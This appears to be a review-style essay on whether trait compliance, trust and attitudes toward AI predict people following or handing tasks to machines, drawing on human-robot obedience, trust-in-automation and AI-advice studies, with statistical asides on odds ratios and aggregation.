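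Avoidance of confrontation is harder to isolate, because it requires looking only at people who kept their answer. People who score high on compliance tend to give way, so those who kept their answer were probably very sure of what they saw, and very sure people may differ from others in how often they hand over. The experimenter should therefore record confidence before the advice appears and compare people who were equally confident.

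All of this assumes that a trait measured with statements about people also applies to machines. Someone who can't bear to upset her supervisor may be comfortable ignoring an AI advisor.

### Personality and obedience to a robot

Haring, Satterfield and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming*, tested how long people would continue a tedious task because a robot asked them to. Participants searched radar images for hostile vehicles, supposedly to practise for a test. They could ask to move on to the test whenever they felt ready. The first four times they asked, a coach urged them to keep practising, in increasingly firm words adapted from Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments. The fifth request ended the session. The researchers measured compliant behaviour as the time between the first request and the fifth.

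In the first experiment, with 60 civilians, people continued for about 22 minutes on average with a human coach and 10 minutes with a robot. In the second, with 91 US Air Force cadets, the averages were about 28 and 9 minutes. The robot's size and resemblance to a human made no significant difference to these times.

Haring and colleagues gave participants a questionnaire on the Big Five personality traits, but did not measure trait compliance. Some of the Big Five are related to compliance. Psychologists originally treated compliance as one facet of agreeableness, and earlier research found that people who score high on Gudjonsson's scale tend to be more neurotic and less extraverted. The table gives each trait's correlation with compliance time among participants who had a robot coach. It omits openness, for which the researchers made no prediction.

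| Trait | Direction the researchers expected | Civilians (40 people) | Cadets (71 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | Positive | .16 | −.19 |
| Conscientiousness | Positive | .37 | .03 |
| Neuroticism | Positive | −.09 | −.05 |
| Extraversion | Negative | .04 | −.20 |

Only the correlation of .37 was statistically significant. (The paper's closing discussion also mentions a link with neuroticism among the civilians and a negative one with conscientiousness among the cadets, but the correlations show neither.)

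The samples are too small to show that conscientiousness matters for civilians but not for cadets. The difference between the correlations of .37 and .03 is not statistically significant (p is about .08), and combining the two groups gives a correlation of roughly .15, which could easily be chance. With 40 people, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it is about .43 or larger, so a modest effect of any of these traits could have gone undetected.

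Even the civilian result may not reflect obedience. A conscientious person might practise longer to pass the test, whatever the coach says, and no group practised without a coach for comparison.

After the first experiment, Haring and colleagues suggested that robots may not seem human enough to engage people's desire for harmony or fear of conflict. If they are right, Gudjonsson's scale should predict behaviour toward a machine less well than behaviour toward a person. The weak results for agreeableness and neuroticism are consistent with this, but the paper doesn't report the same correlations for people with a human coach, and those may have been just as weak.

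Participants also did all the practising themselves, so those who obeyed the robot took on more of the work instead of handing it over. Depending on what a machine asks for, complying with it can therefore mean delegating less.

### Following a rule that nobody enforces

People will also comply with a machine when there is no confrontation to avoid. Suri, Gächter and Kube (2026), in *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures*, showed 977 Americans 20 coins on a screen, each worth 10 cents. One coin disappeared every second, and participants could press a button at any time to keep the rest. The rule was to wait until a minus sign changed to a plus sign, which took 12 seconds, so obeying cost them $1.20 of a possible $2. Nobody enforced the rule, and breaking it harmed no one.

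The researchers told about half of the participants that ChatGPT had chosen the rule, and told the rest that another user of the same online platform had. In the first group 64.3% followed the rule, and in the second 63.9% did. The experiment was large enough to rule out a difference of more than 6.7 percentage points, which the researchers had set as the smallest difference that would matter.

This was compliant behaviour, but again the researchers did not measure the trait. Respect for rules is a more plausible explanation than fear of conflict, which is unlikely because nobody objected or repeated the request. Participants rated how often people should follow the rule in such situations, from "never" to "always", and each step up this four-step scale was associated with a chance of obeying that was 12 percentage points higher. But they gave this rating after the task, so some may have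 been justifying what they had just done. Their general attitudes toward AI did not predict whether they obeyed ChatGPT.

It is less clear whether they were obeying ChatGPT. The researchers presented the rule in both conditions, so participants may have been obeying the researchers, whoever had supposedly chosen the rule. The same ambiguity would arise in a depot. If the screen told operators to use automatic entry, many might do so without any disagreement, and they might be complying with their employer rather than the software.

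The participants who obeyed still pressed the button themselves. The rule affected when they acted, not who acted.

### Trust explains only part of it

An operator may also follow a system because she trusts it. Researchers often treat compliance as evidence of trust, but either can occur without the other.

In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) had students steer a simulated ship away from collisions with the help of an automated aid that recommended a direction. Students followed 76% of its recommendations in the first experiment (72 students) and 74% in the second (56 students). Afterward, they rated how much they had trusted it. The correlation between trust and compliance was .45 in the first experiment. In the second, it was .59 for students who saw how confident the aid was in each recommendation and .67 for those who did not.

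Squaring the correlations shows that rated trust accounted for 20%, 35% and 45% of the variation in compliance, which leaves more than half unexplained in each case. The trait could account for some of the rest, but so could skill, chance and the crudeness of a questionnaire that the researchers wrote for the study. They measured behaviour but not the trait, so their data can't be used to separate these explanations. They also cite a meta-analysis by Patton and Wickens (2024), which found no significant correlation across studies between how much individuals trusted automation and how much they depended on it.

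Even the correlations that Pharmer and colleagues found may overstate the effect of trust. The students did not record a choice before seeing the advice, so "compliance" here means that their choice matched the advice, not that they changed their minds. In the first experiment, students followed correct advice to turn right 82% of the time and correct advice to turn left 61% of the time, probably because the navigation rules they had learned favour turning right. A skilled student would often agree with a mostly accurate aid and come to trust it without ever deferring to it.

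The students always did the steering, so a student who trusted the aid completely had no way to let it take the wheel.

### When people feel they have no choice

People comply with machines for reasons besides trust. In *More Than Trust*, Weerawardhana, Akintunde and colleagues (2024) asked people whether they would do what an unfamiliar robot told them to, and why. Their three pilot studies, with 46, 50 and 50 participants, recorded what people said they would do. They did not measure compliance as a trait or observe actual behaviour.

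In the third study, 94% of participants said they would follow the robot out of a building during a fire alarm. Only 26% would give it their driving licence or another form of ID, and 32% would unplug another robot's cable at its request. Many of the explanations for following the robot had little to do with trusting it, and one person wrote, "my only option is to follow". In the first study, some participants made up a role for the robot that would justify its request, such as checking that visitors were allowed in the building, and others compared it to robots from films.

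People were also more willing to comply when told that a specialist, such as a security guard or maintenance officer, had deployed the robot. The share who would hand over their ID rose from 26% to 38%, and the share who would unplug the cable rose from 32% to 44%. The same people answered both versions, so some may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. But if people comply with a machine partly because of who sent it, a questionnaire about authority and pressure from other people could be relevant after all.

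The same 50 people considered all three requests, so a stable trait can't explain why willingness fell from 94% to 26%. It could still help explain which 13 people would hand over their ID. Only three people refused in the fire, so no questionnaire could do much to predict who they would be.

The same limit applies to the button at the depot. If operators think they have to accept the offer to let the system press it, nearly all of them will, whatever their compliance scores. Compliance is most likely to predict who hands over when about half of the operators accept and all of them believe they are free to refuse.

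## Attitudes toward robots and AI as predictors of handing over

A person's opinion of machines can be a poor predictor of handing over, even though it seems a more obvious one than compliance. Suppose another operator at the depot dislikes AI. He thinks companies use it to watch their staff and then replace them, and he avoids chatbots at home. But he has seen a year of test results for the parcel classifier, which is right on 90% of parcels, while he is right on 80%. When it displays "suspect" after he has chosen "clear", he usually switches, despite his dislike of AI.

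His dislike is a general attitude, meaning an evaluation of AI as a whole. His estimate of 90% is a belief about one system's accuracy. Trust is his willingness to depend on that system for that task. It usually, but not always, follows from the belief. He might rate the classifier at 90% and still refuse to depend on it for parcels addressed to a school, because of the harm its errors could cause. People can also attribute a mind to a system, supposing that it understands or cares about something. He attributes none to the classifier, and that doesn't bother him when the task is reading X-rays.

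For other tasks, people may want an advisor who cares about them. PsyPost's *Simple anthropomorphism can make an AI advisor as trusted as a romantic* describes an experiment in which 376 people considered investment advice about real funds. They were more likely to listen to a romantic partner, or to a partner assisted by AI, than to an AI alone. The suggested reason is that a human intermediary preserves affective trust, which comes from an emotional bond rather than a judgment of competence.

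A person who loves AI but knows that a particular classifier is poor might ignore its recommendations and still gladly let it press the button for a choice she has made herself. Someone who dislikes AI might follow the classifier's recommendations but insist on pressing the button himself, because he doesn't want machines doing people's jobs. If so, beliefs about accuracy would mainly predict whether people revise their choices, while general attitudes would have more influence on whether they delegate execution. This is only a conjecture, but it is a reason to measure beliefs about accuracy and general attitudes separately.

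### What the questionnaires ask

Researchers can use several standard questionnaires. Tatsuya Nomura and colleagues published the Negative Attitudes toward Robots Scale in 2006, and Astrid Schepman and Paul Rodway published the General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale in 2020. *Perceiving AI as an Epistemic Authority or Algority* describes two others that measure expectations of automation. In all four, people rate how much they agree with a list of statements.

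| Questionnaire | Subscales | What the statements are about |
|---|---|---|
| Negative Attitudes toward Robots Scale (14 statements) | Interacting with robots; robots' social influence; emotions in interaction with robots | Unease about a job that involves robots; fear of depending on them too much; feeling relaxed when talking to one (scored in reverse) |
| General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale (20 statements) | Positive; negative | Benefits to the economy and interest in using AI; spying, errors and a sense that AI is sinister |
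| Trust in Automation scale (19 statements) | Reliability and competence; understanding and predictability; propensity to trust; intention of developers; familiarity; trust in automation | Whether a system works, whether its behaviour makes sense, whether its makers mean well, and whether the person tends to trust such systems |
| Perfect Automation Schema (9 statements) | High expectations; all-or-none thinking | Whether automated systems perform perfectly, and whether one mistake makes a system useless |

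The robot questionnaire is poorly suited to the depot because much of it concerns machines that people meet or talk to, and the parcel software has no body and does not converse. One statement comes close to fitting, because it is about hating the idea of robots or AI making judgments.

The AI questionnaire's negative subscale includes statements about both spying and errors. An operator who dislikes AI but knows that the classifier is accurate might agree with the statements about spying and disagree with those about errors. His middling score would hide both his strong dislike of AI and his high opinion of its accuracy.

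Propensity to trust automation is a person's general readiness to trust automated systems before knowing much about a particular one. It should matter most on an operator's first day with a classifier. After a year of test results, she has better grounds for deciding whether to depend on it.

The Perfect Automation Schema bears most directly on disagreement, because its two subscales could have opposite effects. An operator with high expectations may assume that the software is right and that she misread the image. If she also thinks that one mistake makes a system useless, she could stop using the software after a disagreement that she blames on it. Adding the two subscales would hide this difference.

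### Matching the attitude to the act

In 1977 the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein argued that an attitude predicts behaviour best when both concern the same target, action, context and time. The question "How do you feel about AI?" covers every AI system and mentions no action, so it matches handing over a parcel in neither target nor action. A question matched on both would be "How do you feel about letting this classifier enter the answer you have chosen?"

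A study of contraception by Andrew Davidson and James Jaccard (1979) shows how much the specificity of the measured attitude can matter. Women's attitudes toward birth control correlated only .08 with whether they used the pill over the next two years, while their attitudes toward using the pill during those two years correlated .57.

However, the more closely a question matches the behaviour it predicts, the less it helps explain that behaviour. For example, if operators who say they would let the system press the button then do so, the researcher can predict handovers but still doesn't know why they happen.

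General attitudes also predict single acts weakly because so much else affects any one act. An operator might keep one parcel because her hand is already on the button, and hand over the next because she is answering the phone. Over many parcels such accidents average out. If an attitude has a correlation of r with each act, and the acts have a correlation of c with one another, then

correlation with the average of k acts = r × √(k / (1 + (k − 1) × c))

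If an attitude correlates .15 with a single handover (r) and handovers correlate .2 with one another (c), the attitude correlates .31 with the average of 20 handovers. An experiment that offers each person a single handover could therefore miss an attitude that has a visible effect on a month's work.

### Reading an odds ratio

For yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether someone hands over, most papers report logistic regression coefficients as odds ratios instead of log-odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p / (1 − p).

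Suppose 30% of operators with an average attitude hand over, and the odds ratio is 1.5 per standard deviation of attitude. Their odds of handing over are 0.3 / 0.7 = 0.43. For operators one standard deviation above average, the odds are 0.43 × 1.5 = 0.64, and the handover rate is 0.64 / 1.64, or about 39%. For those one standard deviation below average, the odds are 0.43 / 1.5 = 0.29, and the rate is about 22%.

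An odds ratio of 1.5 multiplies the odds by 1.5, not the probability. It is often misread as "one and a half times as likely", which would raise a rate of 30% to 45%. The change in the rate depends on the starting point, so the same odds ratio moves a rate of 5% to about 7% and a rate of 90% to about 93%.

An odds ratio per standard deviation also can't be compared directly with one per point on a five-point scale, because one point may be more or less than a standard deviation.

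### Taking advice from an advisor people would not have picked

The strongest evidence that attitudes matter little comes from investment experiments at City St George's, University of London. *Неприязнь к искусственному интеллекту не уменьшает его влияния на людей* ("Dislike of artificial intelligence does not reduce its influence on people"), a news report in Ракурс, says that more than 1,250 people took part. They first said whether they preferred advice from a human or an AI. They then made an investment, were randomly given advice from one or the other, and could revise the investment with real money at stake. Most preferred a human, but both kinds of advice influenced them equally.

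Two earlier presentations, apparently from the same project, give more detail. *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* (Musso, 2023) describes two experiments, one with 138 people who made 32 rounds of investments and one with 578 people who made 26. The average weight of advice was 0.43, with no difference between human and AI advisors.

"Dislike" may be too strong a word for what these participants felt. Their average rating in the first experiment was 56.8, on a scale where 0 meant a strong preference for an AI advisor, 50 meant indifference and 100 meant a strong preference for a human. Someone who likes AI could give that answer if she likes human advisors slightly more.

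Preferences could also have had an effect even though humans and AI had equal influence on average. If half the participants had followed only humans and the other half only AI, the two averages would still have been equal. Researchers can detect such an effect only by comparing people with different preferences, as Musso did. People with strong preferences took more advice from the advisor they preferred, an exception that Musso (2024) also reports in a conference abstract of the same title. A strong preference thus seems to have some effect on revision, but a mild one has little. The regression also adjusted for people's acceptance of AI technology, which may have removed part of the effect of their general attitudes.

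People's intention to take the advice was a better predictor of what they did than their preference between advisors. We would expect this from Ajzen and Fishbein's principle, because the experimenters measured whether participants took the advice but never let them choose between advisors.

Other research has found a bias against AI advice. The Conversation's *Do people trust AI on financial decisions?* describes a study in which 3,600 Americans imagined receiving advice about the stock market. They were less likely to follow it if they knew AI was involved. But they had no investment to make, so they may have had little besides their opinion of AI by which to judge the advice. In the London experiments, participants could compare each recommendation with their own first answer, and a bad decision could cost them money.

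The London results also seem to conflict with the meta-analysis summarised by the American Marketing Association, in which people deciding whether to follow advice preferred advice from a human. But people can prefer one advisor and still give both advisors' advice the same weight, as most of Musso's participants did.

Even a specific reason to distrust an AI may not make people resist it. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), people chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share who chose it by over 20 percentage points. When it promoted the worse fund, it lowered that share by almost 30 points. It was just as influential when the researchers presented it as a bank's chatbot and disclosed the bank's interest. Perhaps the disclosure didn't reduce people's trust,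 or perhaps they trusted the chatbot less and followed it anyway. In either case, a questionnaire about AI developers' intentions might have predicted little.

All these participants entered their own investment choices, so the results concern revision or choice and not delegated execution.

### Trust in automation and deference

*Perceiving AI as an Epistemic Authority or Algority* (2026) reports a survey of 610 people, recruited first among computer science students in Milan and then through the students' contacts. The researchers use "algority" for a person's tendency to treat an algorithm as an authority where they might otherwise defer to a human expert. They ran the survey between November 2022 and January 2024, so many respondents had little experience of AI chatbots.

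Respondents completed five items from the Trust in Automation scale, covering propensity to trust and trust itself, and all nine from the Perfect Automation Schema. They then answered questions about imaginary situations. In one, a navigation system and a friend suggested different routes. In others, respondents said whether they would want an AI or humans to judge them in a criminal case, interview them for a job or assess their creditworthiness.

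Trust in automation was the best predictor among the scales, but its correlations were small. They were .16 for following the navigation system, .18 for wanting an AI judge in a criminal case and .26 for replacing experts with AI. Where the correlations were statistically significant, trust accounted for about 2% to 7% of the variation in answers.

The result for experts is less certain than the others. People with high and low trust differed only slightly in their attitudes toward replacing experts (r = .07), and the difference was not statistically significant. Splitting people into two groups discards some information, but that should normally reduce a correlation of .26 only to about .2.

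The researchers conclude that such differences are too small to matter in practice. That is fair for predicting what one person will do, but an organisation might still notice them. For the navigation question, the comparison between high and low trust gave an effect size of .11. If respondents had simply picked one of the two routes, with half picking each, about 55% of the more trusting group would have followed the system, compared with 45% of the less trusting group. That difference would be visible in the records of a depot that handles thousands of parcels a day.

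None of the answers measured delegated execution, though. In the navigation question, people choose between advisors but would still drive the car themselves. In the questions about judges and interviewers, respondents choose who should make a decision about them, whereas an operator who delegates gives up a decision of her own.

### Past delegation as a predictor

People's experience of handing over a task may predict their willingness to delegate to a machine better than their opinion of AI does. In *Adopting AI*, Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues (2023) surveyed representative samples of 1,000 American adults in 2018 and again in 2020 about autonomous vehicles, surgery, weapons and cyber defence. They expected people who already let someone else drive them to be more willing to let a machine drive them.

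In 2020, 42% of people who had never used ride-sharing apps supported autonomous vehicles, compared with over 60% of those who had. Only 32% of non-users said they would ride in one, compared with about 54% of users, an odds ratio of roughly 2.5. The share was 50% among people who had used the apps a few times a year and higher among more frequent users. Ride-sharing use remained clearly linked to support for autonomous vehicles after the researchers adjusted for demographics and experience with AI.

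People without a driving licence also have to let others drive. They supported autonomous vehicles slightly more than licence holders did (2.52 against 2.37 on a four-point scale), but the difference was not statistically significant. Only 123 respondents had no licence, and some of them may have had health problems that affected their answers.

Support was also higher among people with high familiarity with AI than among those with low familiarity, by 9% for autonomous vehicles and 10% for autonomous surgery. Support was linked to using AI at home, at work or to choose music and films, but not to scores on questions about how AI works. Using AI may make people more favourable to it, or people who like AI may use it more.

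People who like AI more don't always use it more. Ракурс relays the London researchers' observation that young people dislike AI more than older people do, yet use it more. An attitude questionnaire given to a whole workforce could therefore predict handovers badly just because it picks up differences between age groups.

Horowitz and colleagues also report that people are less willing to accept machines for tasks they are used to doing themselves. If this is right, experienced operators might be reluctant to hand over action even if they like AI in general. But the comparison between people with and without a driving licence supports the claim only weakly, and people were no more favourable to autonomous surgery than to autonomous vehicles, even though few of them are used to performing surgery.

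### Trust in a particular agent

In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked people directly about handing tasks to AI agents. Between April and July 2026, they surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI before. Participants considered nine tasks, one from each of nine areas of life such as travel, personal finance and mental health, and rated how much of each task they would want an AI to do if it could do the whole task, from 0 ("none") to 4 ("the entire amount").

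The researchers measured general attitude toward AI once per person and trust in the AI agent separately for each task. In the main regression, each extra point of trust on a five-point scale was associated with a score 0.47 higher on the scale of how much to hand over. Each step up in general attitude was associated with a score only 0.03 higher, which was not statistically significant (p = .468). Given the standard error, an effect of general attitude above about 0.10 would be hard to reconcile with the data.

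An alternative analysis put the odds ratio for trust at 3.03 per point. About 41% of all answers were "a lot" or "the entire amount", and one more point of trust would raise that share to about 68%.

General attitudes may still matter, because the regression compared people who trusted the agent equally. If liking AI makes people trust a particular agent more, that effect shows up in the regression as an effect of trust. For example, if each step of general attitude added 0.3 points of trust, it would indirectly add 0.3 × 0.47 = 0.14 to the amount people wanted to hand over, several times the direct estimate.

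Trust also had an advantage as a predictor. A person's general attitude was the same for all nine tasks, so it couldn't explain why she would hand over more of her travel planning (average answer 2.40) than of her emotional support (1.51). Participants also rated trust and delegation in the same sitting, so some may have matched one answer to the other.

Experience mattered here as well, since people who had already used AI for a task had 1.42 times the odds of wanting to hand over more of it. Together with the ride-sharing evidence, this suggests that asking an operator whether she has let software enter answers before may be more informative than asking what she thinks of AI.

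The survey's main question doesn't separate deciding from acting, but people's answers in their own words give some indication of which they wanted from the AI. Those who wanted at least some automation described how the AI should do the task. In 48.0% of usable answers, they asked it to perform the task or take an action. One person wanted it to find appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often want to keep some oversight or the final say. Only 8.8% of answers explicitly asked for this, although others may have taken it for granted.

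### Whether stated willingness can replace observation

Attitude questionnaires might predict what people say they would hand over but not what they actually hand over. Horowitz and colleagues found a gap even between two kinds of stated opinion. In 2020, average support for autonomous vehicles was 2.41 on a four-point scale, but average willingness to ride in one was 2.19. People may become more cautious as the question gets closer to their own safety. If so, their willingness could be lower still when they are offered an actual ride.

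Hypothetical answers aren't always too high, however. In Hüholt and Szech's charity experiment, people delegated to an AI slightly less often when the decision was hypothetical than when it was real. But they delegated to an AI more often than to a person by only 5 percentage points when the decision was hypothetical, compared with 14 when it was real.

Stated willingness can predict who will hand over even if it is a poor estimate of how many will. For example, twice as many operators might say they would hand over as really do, but those who say yes could still be the more likely ones to do it. Testing this requires asking people first and then giving them the option. Musso did this in experiments on following advice, and stated intentions had some predictive value. Horowitz and colleagues and Wheeler and colleagues surveyed people but did not then give them the option.

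Hüholt and Szech suspected that people may adjust their opinion of AI to justify delegating to it, so researchers should give operators an attitude questionnaire before their shift, preferably on an earlier day.

An attitude could also affect how people respond to disagreement without affecting how often they hand over in general. An operator who likes AI may assume that she misread the image when the software contradicts her, while one who dislikes it may assume that the software is wrong. Suppose all operators hand over 30% of parcels after agreement. After disagreement, those one standard deviation above the average attitude hand over 39% and those one standard deviation below hand over 22%. The average hardly moves, so to detect the difference, the regression needs a term for the combination:

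log-odds of handing over = a + b × attitude + c × disagreement + d × attitude × disagreement

Disagreement is 1 when the advisor disagrees and 0 when it agrees, and attitude is measured in standard deviations from the average. In this example b and c are zero, and d is the logarithm of 1.5, or about 0.41. Estimating d usually takes many more people than estimating b or c, because d depends on a difference between two differences.
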